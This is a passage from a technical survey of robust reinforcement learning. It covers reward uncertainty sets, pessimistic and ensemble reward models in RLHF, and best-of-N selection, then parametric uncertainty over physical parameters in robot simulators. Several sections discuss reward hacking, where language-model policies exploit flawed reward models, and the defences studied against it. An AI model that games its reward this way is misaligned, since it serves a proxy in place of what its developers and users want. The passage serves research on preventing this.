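| Glucose | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.71 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

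Max-Min beat the reference policy on the true reward in every task, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. ORPO beat Max-Min in three of the other four tasks, so Max-Min's extra caution usually lowered its true reward. Part of Max-Min's worst-case advantage comes from better estimation. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the policy visits a state-action pair than the reference policy does, and Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min's network for longer. In the glucose task, the same extra training improved ORPO's worst case from −27.5 to −8.79.

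A more serious problem is that every Max-Min policy scores below 0 in the last column. The reference policy's worst case is exactly 0, because the set fixes its average reward and the policy incurs no penalty. By its own objective, each Max-Min policy is therefore worse than the policy it was supposed to improve on, even though training in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks started from a copy of the reference policy. Either the training failed to maximise the objective or the worst-case estimates are badly off. Either way, these numbers don't guarantee that the policies avoid hacking, even if the assumed r is right. The gains in true reward are still evidence that the penalty helps in practice.

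### Choosing r and the states nobody visits

Liu and colleagues chose r by training policies with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and looking for the best worst-case return. But each value of r defines a different uncertainty set, so this search compares guarantees against different adversaries. It provides no evidence about how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward.

The choice of r matters a great deal. In the tomato task, where the reference policy scores 5.96, Max-Min's true reward was 0.13 at r = 0.1, 8.24 at r = 0.4 and 0.16 at r = 0.7. Liu and colleagues attribute poor results at low r to excessive caution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a merely overcautious policy would stay close to the reference policy and score about 6. Unstable training seems more likely.

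A designer who can get true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour could estimate the correlation r directly. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for r and training with its lower bound. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. Using 0.58 instead of 0.7 raises the penalty weight from 1.0 to 1.4. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising regret over r, but they haven't tested either idea.

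Even a correct r does not constrain the reward of state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation weights each pair by how often that policy visits it. Gadot and colleagues had to rule out such zero weights in their weighted reward balls. The rewards of rarely visited pairs are barely constrained. If a pair accounts for one in 10,000 of the reference policy's visits and has an average proxy reward, its true reward at r = 0.4 can be about 92 standard deviations below the mean.

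In theory, then, a policy's worst case is infinitely bad if it could visit even one unseen pair. Liu and colleagues leave such visits out of the worst-case figures and report their frequency separately. In the traffic task, ORPO visited unseen pairs about 0.04 per cent of the time, and Max-Min never did. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, their network detected no unseen pairs for any method, which they say may reflect the network's limitations.

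### Restricting the reward to known features

Many rewards in the correlated set are implausible. For example, the set allows a reward for driving that depends on the exact position of one car. Liu and colleagues therefore also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features:

$$R(s,a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \theta_2 \phi_2(s,a) + \cdots, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0$$

In the traffic task, the features φ are speed, smooth acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can choose only the weights θ, and the resulting reward must still have correlation r with the proxy. There are then only three unknown weights, instead of an unknown reward for every state-action pair. This also limits the damage the adversary can do in states that the reference policy never visits, because the same weights apply everywhere.

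The restriction greatly improves the guarantee when the features are right. With the proxy's own features, the linear version of Max-Min had a worst case of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, both above the reference policy's 0. Against the same adversary, the general version scored −0.06 and −1.11, and ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41.

Liu and colleagues then gave the adversary the features of the true reward, which include commute time in the traffic task and political cost in the pandemic task. The linear policy's worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so it was no longer guaranteed to beat the reference policy. The general version's worst case stayed the same to two decimal places. A feature-based set protects against wrong weights but not against the omission of a feature that matters, and the proxy omits one in both tasks.

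The worst-case weights can at least show a designer where a policy is vulnerable. When the adversary could use political cost against ORPO's pandemic policy, it gave that feature a weight of 0.95. But the weights can only reveal weaknesses that involve features someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues didn't try the linear version on the glucose task, because choosing suitable health measures requires medical knowledge.

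Their algorithm also uses a different set from the one stated. It replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them, which gives a simple formula, and requires the weights on those mixtures to be non-negative. This doesn't ensure that the weights on the original features are non-negative.

### Uncertain rewards for language models

Text generation fits the assumption of known dynamics very well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. For a single response, almost all the uncertainty is therefore in the reward. The assumption fails when a conversation continues or the model uses outside tools, because the replies from the user or the tools are uncertain.

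In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The scores are least reliable for responses unlike the ones people compared.

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general rule for doing so. Let p be the distribution of possible scores for one response, such as an equal weight on each ensemble member. An adversary replaces p with another distribution Q but incurs a cost of β times the KL divergence from p:

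$$\tilde r = \min_Q\ \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}$$

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) e^(−r/β), which gives more weight to low scores. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

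The divergence from Q* is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. The pessimistic effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary acts on each response separately, as with independent reward bounds, so developers can use r̃ as the reward in their existing training method.

### Mean, minimum and variance rules

Hahami and colleagues show that this formula connects three rules that developers already used. When β is very large, changing p costs too much and r̃ is the mean score. As β approaches 0, r̃ approaches the lowest score. For values in between, expanding the formula gives

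$$\tilde r = \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta} + \cdots$$

The first two terms are the variance rule, which lowers the score when ensemble members disagree. The rule is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the population variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Variance rule |
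|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two models that gave low scores from 20 to 65 per cent. The variance rule isn't cautious enough here because it doesn't account for how far those two scores lie from the rest. At β = 0.1 it is far too cautious, giving −2.6 although no model scored the response below −1. The exact formula always stays between the minimum and the mean.

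Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent with five members. For a small β, however, the exact formula is the better choice in the example. Hahami and colleagues also set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training, which leaves one fewer parameter to choose. This isn't necessary, because how far a policy may move from the reference model and how much to distrust the scores are separate choices.

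### Training a pessimistic reward model

A developer can also make a single reward model pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. For each prompt, they generate 64 responses and select the one with the highest score.
2. They adjust the reward model to lower the selected responses' scores relative to those of a reference policy.
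3. In the same update, they penalise the reward model for errors in predicting the human comparisons.

The uncertainty set here is roughly all the reward models that fit the human data well. A response can keep its high score only if the data support that score.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarising online posts, using language models with about a billion parameters. They used a larger model to judge how often each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

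| Reward model used in training | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking, but the pessimistic one didn't. Pessimism could therefore replace the penalty on this task, though its win rate of 40.8 per cent was hardly better than the 40.2 per cent that the ordinary method achieved with the penalty. Using both was too cautious. The benefit of pessimism was clearer when selecting the best of 64 responses, where the win rate rose from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent.

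Xu and colleagues also prove that the selection policy for their pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other selection policy that the human data cover adequately. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. Like the correlated set, the method offers no guarantee about behaviour that the data don't cover.

### Selecting the best of many responses

Reward hacking can occur without training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. A larger N increases the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates.

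Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the reward model's scores for unusual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its error tends to be larger on unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the score. The table gives accuracy with 512 responses per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

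| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent at its best N and then declined at larger N. The penalty prevented this decline and improved the result slightly. On the two harder tests, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response. Using the reward model's scores made results worse on those tests, and subtracting a penalty from the scores recovered only part of the loss.

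Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model preferred a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, and the penalty favoured a short, correct one that did. A method that recognises typical formatting will help on any test that requires that formatting, even if the method detects few errors of reasoning.

Yu and colleagues argue that limiting the distribution of selected responses is too conservative, because it penalises all unusual responses alike. The same objection applies to the chi-squared penalties above, which depend on how rare a state-action pair is, not on whether the proxy is likely to be wrong there. Yu and colleagues' penalty at least uses the reward model's features. When they replaced these with a random network's features, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0 to 74.9 per cent at the same penalty strength.

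### Errors that every ensemble member shares

The ensemble rules work only when at least one reward model gives a bad response a low score. If all ten models give it a score of 1, the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the exact effective reward are all 1. Such a shared error is likely when the models learned from the same data. For example, if the human judges tended to prefer long answers, every model may score long answers too highly.

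Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the objection precise. Suppose each of J members has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent part u. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the independent part of their error, and disagreement between members does not measure the shared part. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, an ensemble of J members is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten members are equivalent to about 1.8 independent members, and adding more cannot raise this above 2.

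Searching over more responses makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if large errors are sufficiently rare, the expected loss from picking the response with the highest average score out of K is at most proportional to √(log K). Increasing K from 16 to 512 raises this bound by half.

Ensembles also have some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's responses, and derives how fast averaging several reward models brings the proxy closer to the true reward. But averaging can remove only errors that differ between members, so this supports diverse ensembles and doesn't answer the objection about shared errors.

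An ensemble of different kinds of models may still not be diverse enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Liu and colleagues' comparison probably understates how well ensembles can work. Their ensemble raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, less than Max-Min or ORPO did. But it consisted of five copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that ensembles work better when their members differ before fine-tuning.

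No rule based only on the members' scores can detect a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by raising the assumed true quality of a response and lowering every member's error by the same amount, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as a program that checks answers or a fresh human judgement. One noisy check isn't enough to measure the error, because the check's noise can't be distinguished from an error that all members share. With two checks whose errors are independent, the noise cancels out in the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. If the outside information comes as scores on the reference policy's responses, a designer could also use it to estimate r for the correlated set.

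## How are uncertainty sets built over physical parameters such as mass and friction?

A designer builds an uncertainty set over physical parameters by choosing a range for each one, such as the friction of a floor or the mass of a robot's torso. Each combination of values determines the transition probabilities for every state-action pair. In the previous section, limiting the adversary to a few reward weights gave stronger guarantees than letting it choose the reward of every state-action pair. A parametric set similarly limits the adversary's choice of transition kernel, because the adversary can vary only the physical parameters.

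### One weight for the whole path

Let ψ be a vector of parameters and Ψ the set of values it can take. A formula or a simulator turns each ψ into a complete kernel P_ψ, and the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{U} = \{P_\psi : \psi \in \Psi\}$$

Building an uncertainty set over physical parameters can replace a huge number of unknown probabilities with a few ranges. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) study a Mars rover model with about 1.7 million states and 9.6 million transitions, but only six unknown parameters.

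It also changes how cautious the policy is. Suppose a robot of unknown mass must follow a path with two difficult points, A and B. The robot will slip at A if it is light and struggle at B if it is heavy.

| Case | Success at A | Success at B | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light robot | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Heavy robot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Adversary changes the weight midway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

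The robot completes the path with probability 0.54 whether it is light or heavy. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the weight separately at A and B, so the adversary makes the robot light at A and heavy at B, and the probability falls to 0.36. If the robot has another option worth 0.5, it takes that option under the rectangular set, even though the path is better at either weight.

The error grows with the length of the path. With five such pairs of points in a row, the true worst case is about 0.046 and the rectangular worst case is about 0.006. But the rectangular figure for one pair, 0.36, would be correct for a robot that might drop a heavy load between A and B and pick one up again elsewhere, so the designer has to know whether the parameter can change along the path.

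The parametric set is coupled, so the earlier hardness results apply to it, and robust value iteration returns 0.36 instead of 0.54.

### Estimating the parameters from data

Schnitzer and colleagues assume that a designer knows how each transition probability depends on the parameters, but not the parameters' values. In their rover example, the probability that a command reaches the rover is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The coefficients v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position and are known, while θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two satellite channels. Their method first uses observed transitions to compute a confidence interval for each probability. It then keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once:

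$$l \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u \quad \text{for every observed interval } [l, u]$$

Data from one place can therefore reduce uncertainty in another. For example, let the weight w of the robot on the path run from 0 (light) to 1 (heavy), and let its probability of success be 0.6 + 0.3w at A and 0.9 − 0.3w at B. If trials at A show that the success probability there is between 0.72 and 0.78, then w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the success probability at B is also between 0.72 and 0.78. Without the formulas linking both probabilities to w, the success probability at B could be anything from 0 to 1 until the robot is tried there.

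The set of remaining parameter values is still coupled, so Schnitzer and colleagues replace it with one of three larger, rectangular sets:

- **Pair by pair.** The adversary can choose different parameter values for each state-action pair, as long as each choice fits all the data.
- **Expression by expression.** The method finds the lowest and highest value of each distinct probability formula and keeps only these intervals.
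- **Parameter by parameter.** The method finds a range for each parameter separately, then computes the probability intervals from those ranges.

They compared these sets with plain intervals, which already pooled the data for transitions with identical formulas. Each method used 100,000 simulated runs to compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model. The aircraft and rover values are probabilities of success, and the engagement values are expected rewards.

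| Set | Aircraft | Engagement | Mars rover (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.67 to 0.81 | 38.4 to 49.3 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Parameter by parameter | 0.62 to 0.83 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 0.04 to 0.92 |
| Expression by expression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Pair by pair | 0.73 to 0.76 | 39.8 to 45.0 | none within two hours |

The expression-by-expression set was nearly as tight as the pair-by-pair set and took little longer than plain intervals on these benchmarks. For the rover, it guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.60, whereas plain intervals gave no guarantee.

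Separate ranges for each parameter did worst in two of the three columns, because they discard information in the data about combinations of parameters. For example, the data may show that the average of two reliabilities is close to 0.5, although each could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Separate ranges would still allow both to be 0.3, which would make the average 0.3. Most robotics experiments also use separate ranges, usually chosen by hand.

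All three sets still let the adversary switch parameters midway, but switching does less damage once the data have narrowed the adversary's choices. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, an adversary that switches can lower the path's success probability to 0.52, while one that must keep w fixed can lower it only to 0.56. Both are above 0.5, so the robot now takes the path.

Sometimes no parameter values fit all the intervals. If the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most 0.001 at the confidence level in these experiments. An empty set is therefore strong evidence that the formulas are wrong, an error that plain intervals alone would never reveal. The designer can then return to plain intervals, but should compute them without pooling, because pooling also relies on the formulas.

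### Training against a simulator

A physics simulator has no short formula for its transition probabilities, but a designer can set its parameters and run it. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, used this to train neural-network policies for a worst-case parameter. Their algorithm, M2TD3, extends TD3, a standard method with two kinds of network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the return that follows from an action. M2TD3 also gives the critic the parameter ψ as an input, while the actor sees only the state. Training repeats these steps:

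1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a value of ψ and sets the simulator to it. It stores every transition together with ψ.
2. The critic Q(s, a, ψ) learns to match the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the same ψ.
3. The actor, written π(s), changes to increase the average of Q(s, π(s), ψ̂) over stored states, where ψ̂ is the current estimate of the worst parameter.
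4. At the same time, ψ̂ changes to decrease that average.

The adversary in step 4 follows the critic's gradient, so it can get stuck at a parameter that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. M2TD3 therefore keeps several candidates for ψ̂ and trains the actor against the worst of them. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. In a pole-balancing task with unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

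### A running robot with three unknowns

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. In one of their tasks, HalfCheetah 3, a two-legged robot must run forward. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite that adopts these tasks, lists the parameters of HalfCheetah 3.

| Parameter | Range | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the ground | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.4 |
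| Mass of the torso | 0.1 to 7.0 | 6.36 |
| Mass of the back thigh | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.53 |

The set is a box whose centre is far from the reference values. Friction can be ten times its reference value, and the torso can lose almost all its mass but gain only about 10 per cent. These ranges make a hard test, but they don't describe the likely errors of any particular robot.

Tanabe and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every policy on a grid of 1,000 parameter combinations, with ten values for each parameter and 30 runs per combination. The worst-case score is the lowest average return on the grid, so a combination between grid points could be worse.

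| Method | Worst case | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 930 | 3,790 |
| SoftM2TD3, which optimises a softer worst case | 1,530 | 4,020 |
| M2-DDPG, an M2TD3 variant built on an older algorithm | 1,200 | 3,390 |
| M3DDPG, worst parameter at every step | −660 | 580 |
| RARL, policy and adversary take turns | −810 | −210 |
| Domain randomization | 1,090 | 5,540 |

Domain randomization, which trains on parameters drawn at random from the box, beat M2TD3 even in the worst case. M2TD3 therefore didn't find the policy with the best worst-case performance. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training is less stable than training for average performance.

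M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization in 13 of the 19 tasks. Two of the six exceptions were versions of other tasks with narrower parameter ranges. In the narrow version of HalfCheetah, domain randomization had a worst-case return of 6,760, compared with 5,270 for M2TD3. When the return hardly varies across the set, a policy that does well on average also does well in the worst case, so the added difficulty of optimising for the worst case outweighs the benefit.

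The comparison of M2-DDPG with M3DDPG comes closest to testing the light-and-heavy problem. Both build on the same older algorithm, DDPG, but M3DDPG assumes the worst parameter at each step, whereas M2-DDPG assumes the parameter stays fixed. M3DDPG's worst-case return was 1,860 lower, which Tanabe and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

The *RRLS* experiments rescale scores so that ordinary TD3, trained only on the reference parameter values, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Across five tasks with three parameters each, domain randomization averaged 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 over the grid. Scores varied widely between training runs, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that this often prevents firm conclusions.

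### Fixed, per-step and slowly changing parameters

A manufacturing error in a robot's mass stays the same from one step to the next, while a worn joint may loosen gradually. Neither matches an adversary that can change the mass completely at every step. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, propose a compromise in which the parameter can move only a distance L per step:

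$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

With L = 0 the parameter stays fixed, and with a large enough L it can jump anywhere in the set. For values in between, the adversary's options depend on the current parameter, so the state in the robust Bellman equation has to be the pair (s, ψ). Value iteration then converges, but the resulting policy requires the current value of ψ, which for a pendulum means its mass and rod length.

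A real robot usually can't observe physical parameters such as mass and friction, so Zouitine and colleagues trained three versions of their agent. The first receives the parameters, the second receives the previous state and action, from which it may partly infer the parameters, and the third receives only the current state. The convergence guarantee covers only the first version.

They rescaled each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1 and set L = 0.001, which is just enough for one parameter to cross its full range in a 1,000-step episode. The table averages results over five tasks, on the same scale as before. The time-constrained versions are based on M2TD3.

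| Method | Slow drift, worst case | Fixed, worst case | Fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 on reference values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Time-constrained, state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Time-constrained, with previous step | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Time-constrained, sees parameter | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The state-only version scored almost three times as high as M2TD3 under slow drift and about the same when the worst parameter stayed fixed. It therefore seems less conservative without scoring lower in the fixed worst case, though not in every task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored −0.06 with the worst parameter fixed, no better than ordinary TD3.

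The scores in the drift column are also very close to those in the column of fixed averages. An adversary that moves this slowly may do little damage before the episode ends, so the drift test may mostly measure average performance. That would explain why domain randomization beats M2TD3 on it.

Of the three versions, the one that sees the parameter has the lowest worst-case performance when the parameter is held fixed. Extra information can't lower the best achievable worst case, so the problem must lie in the training. Either the optimiser failed to find the best policy, or training against drifting parameters prepared the policy poorly for parameters that stay at their worst values.

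Zouitine and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the robust return can change with time for policies that don't see the parameter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the kernel changes by at most L_P per step, the robust return changes by at most γL_P/(1 − γ)² per step, plus a term for changes in the reward. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, the first term is 9.9 per step. Returns can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative after 11 steps.

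### Solving one fixed environment at a time

If the parameter stays fixed, another approach is to avoid the game with an adversary and solve ordinary problems one after another. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call their version incremental worst-case search (IWOCS). It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary policy for one parameter value, and record the value of each action in each state.
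2. For each action, take the lowest value recorded under any parameter so far. The candidate policy picks the action for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Search the whole set for the parameter under which the candidate does worst.
4. Stop if the candidate's return there matches the value from step 2. Otherwise, train on that parameter and return to step 2.

IWOCS gets the right answer on the path with points A and B. The path is worth 0.54 to both a light robot and a heavy one, so the lowest value is 0.54 and the candidate takes the path.

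However, the method can overestimate values, because each recorded value assumes the robot will later act as if it knew its weight. Suppose a door leads to two paths, and a light robot can take only the left one and a heavy robot only the right. Going through the door is worth 1 in both ordinary problems, so step 2 gives it a value of 1. A robot that doesn't know its weight can guarantee only a 0.5 probability of success, by choosing a path at random. Training again on the worst parameter adds nothing new, so the search makes no further progress. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that IWOCS may not converge to the robust value. Their argument for the method relies on rectangular sets, and the MuJoCo sets aren't rectangular.

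On 11 MuJoCo tasks, IWOCS still achieved an average worst-case score of 1.88, on a scale where M2TD3 scores 1, with the same total number of training steps. A grid search in step 3 raised this average to 2.04. Scores varied widely between tasks. IWOCS scored 6.34 on a hopping robot with two unknown parameters, but −0.27 on the corresponding Ant task. On HalfCheetah 3 it scored 0.56, below domain randomization's 1.10.

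Some of IWOCS's advantage over M2TD3 may come from recognising the environment during use. The neural-network version of IWOCS learns to predict the next state for each parameter it has trained on. It uses that parameter's recorded values only if the latest prediction was accurate, and otherwise uses a policy trained with domain randomization. A prediction can be inaccurate because the state is unfamiliar, but also because the robot has a different mass. M2TD3's actor doesn't receive this information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of solving fixed problems.

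Zouitine and colleagues also describe M2TD3 as a method for parameters that change at every step. But the version Tanabe and colleagues published assumes that the parameter ψ is fixed within each episode, and its critic uses the same ψ before and after each transition. M2TD3's lower scores are therefore not good evidence against per-step adversaries. M3DDPG, which does assume a per-step adversary, averaged 0.15.

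### A penalty instead of a search

When the parameter range is small, a formula can approximate the adversary's choice. Let g(ψ) be the expected value of the next state under parameter ψ, and let the set be a ball of radius ρ around the nominal value ψ₀. If g is nearly linear within the ball, its minimum is approximately

$$\min_{\|\psi - \psi_0\| \le \rho} g(\psi) \approx g(\psi_0) - \rho\,\|\nabla g(\psi_0)\|$$

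The gradient ∇g measures how strongly the next state's value depends on each parameter. The penalty is therefore large where a small change in friction could make the robot fall, and zero where friction makes no difference.

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker's *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2023) proposes Uncertainty Set Regularization, which adds a penalty of this kind to an existing training method. If the designer doesn't know how large the set should be, the method uses the value function to generate one. The paper reports more robust performance on a control benchmark with changed parameters, and in transferring policies from simulation to the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The transfer test matters because a simulator can differ from a real robot in ways that the designer's chosen parameters don't capture.

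The penalty has the same weakness as other per-step methods. On the path, with a nominal weight of w = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, it lowers the success probabilities at A and B from 0.75 to 0.6 each, so their product is again 0.36.

### Forces, motors and sensors

The uncertain parameters can also be external forces on the robot. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary applies such a force at each step. The *RRLS* suite includes uncertainty sets over these forces. For HalfCheetah, the adversary controls six force components, two each on the torso, the back foot and the front foot, and each lies between −3 and 3. Changing the parameters at every step is more realistic for forces than for mass, since a gust of wind can change direction from one moment to the next.

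For motor errors, the adversary can alter the action. One method in the suite, NR-MDP, carries out a mixture of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, a + (1-\alpha)\, b$$

Forces and altered actions both change the probabilities of the next state, so they are still uncertainty in the transition kernel. Sensor errors leave those probabilities unchanged but give the policy inaccurate information about the robot's state. This makes the problem partially observable, so remembering past observations can help.

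Protection against one kind of error may not carry over to another. Zouitine and colleagues took policies trained with NR-MDP to withstand altered actions and tested them on robots with changed masses and friction. The policies' average worst-case score was −0.58, below ordinary TD3's score of 0. Designers should therefore identify which kinds of error are likely before estimating how large they might be.

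### Parameters in continuous time

Mass and friction belong to equations of motion, which describe change at every instant. A transition kernel also depends on how often the controller acts. Halving the control interval changes every transition probability but leaves the robot's mass the same. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define the uncertainty set directly on the equations of motion:

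$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \bar f(t, x, u) + g_\xi(t, x, u), \qquad \xi \in \Xi$$

Here x is the state, u is the control, f̄ is the nominal model, and g_ξ is a deviation that depends on the parameters ξ. For example, a cart with velocity v might have a nominal acceleration of u − 0.4v and a deviation of −ξv, where ξ is the error in the drag coefficient. The policy minimises the total cost over a fixed period for the worst ξ.

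To find that ξ, the adversary needs to know how the cost J depends on it. Veeravalli and colleagues prove that, for a given sequence of controls and each single parameter ξᵢ,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \xi_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \sum_j p_j(t)\, \frac{\partial f_{\xi,j}}{\partial \xi_i}\, dt\right]$$

where f_ξ is the sum of f̄ and g_ξ, and p_j(t) is the extra future cost, per unit, of a small increase in component j of the state at time t. The formula adds up, over the whole run, how much the parameter changes the motion and how much that change matters. For the cart, drag has the greatest effect when the cart is moving fast and losing speed would be expensive. The algorithm computes these extra costs by working backwards from the end of the run, then moves ξ in the direction that raises the cost, without leaving Ξ.

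In experiments on a control problem with neural-network dynamics, Veeravalli and colleagues found that these methods clearly outperformed discrete-time robust methods. Their theory assumes smooth dynamics, so it doesn't directly cover most walking robots, whose feet hit the ground with sudden impacts.

They also construct a rectangular parametric set from a linear model, but the model must have at least as many features as there are state-action pairs on the grid. The adversary can then adjust each pair separately, so the advantage of having only a few parameters is lost.

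### Weaker disturbances where mistakes are costly

A disturbance that is harmless on open ground can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. If training uses the same maximum strength everywhere, the adversary can ruin the task at the bridge, and the agent may never learn to cross it. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the adversary by how much return it leaves achievable. For a chosen fraction α, a disturbance is allowed at a state-action pair only if

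$$Q_{\text{disturbed}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Each Q is the best return a policy can achieve from that pair when trained for the given conditions. If crossing the bridge yields a return of 10 normally and 0 in the worst case, α = 0.3 requires the adversary to keep a return of at least 3 achievable.

The rule also limits how much nominal return the agent gives up for safety. Apart from a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action only if the worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss under the nominal model. In the ramp-and-corridor example from the first section, taking the corridor lowers the nominal return by 2. With α = 0.3, the robot takes it only when the worst-case gain exceeds about 0.86, which requires ρ above about 0.29. The ordinary robust policy switches at ρ = 0.2, where the worst-case gain is zero.

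Schott and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world with a large uncertainty set. Ordinary robust value iteration avoided the path to the goal, while their version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. For larger problems, they train a critic to estimate how strong a disturbance can be in each situation. With intermediate values of α, the policies were robust to a wide range of disturbance strengths and kept their nominal performance. These policies outperformed those trained with a fixed maximum strength or one drawn at random.

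Reducing the set makes the method useful for training but weakens the guarantee. If the real bridge is as slippery as the original worst case, the reduced set doesn't include those conditions. The permitted strength also depends on how much the agent could lose, even though a robot's mass stays the same when it steps onto a bridge.

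## What if the policy must be ready for several possible target environments?

If the policy may run in any one of several environments, the designer can model each as a complete MDP and score each policy by its returns across all of them. The best policy then depends on how the designer combines those returns into one score and on whether the policy can identify its environment.

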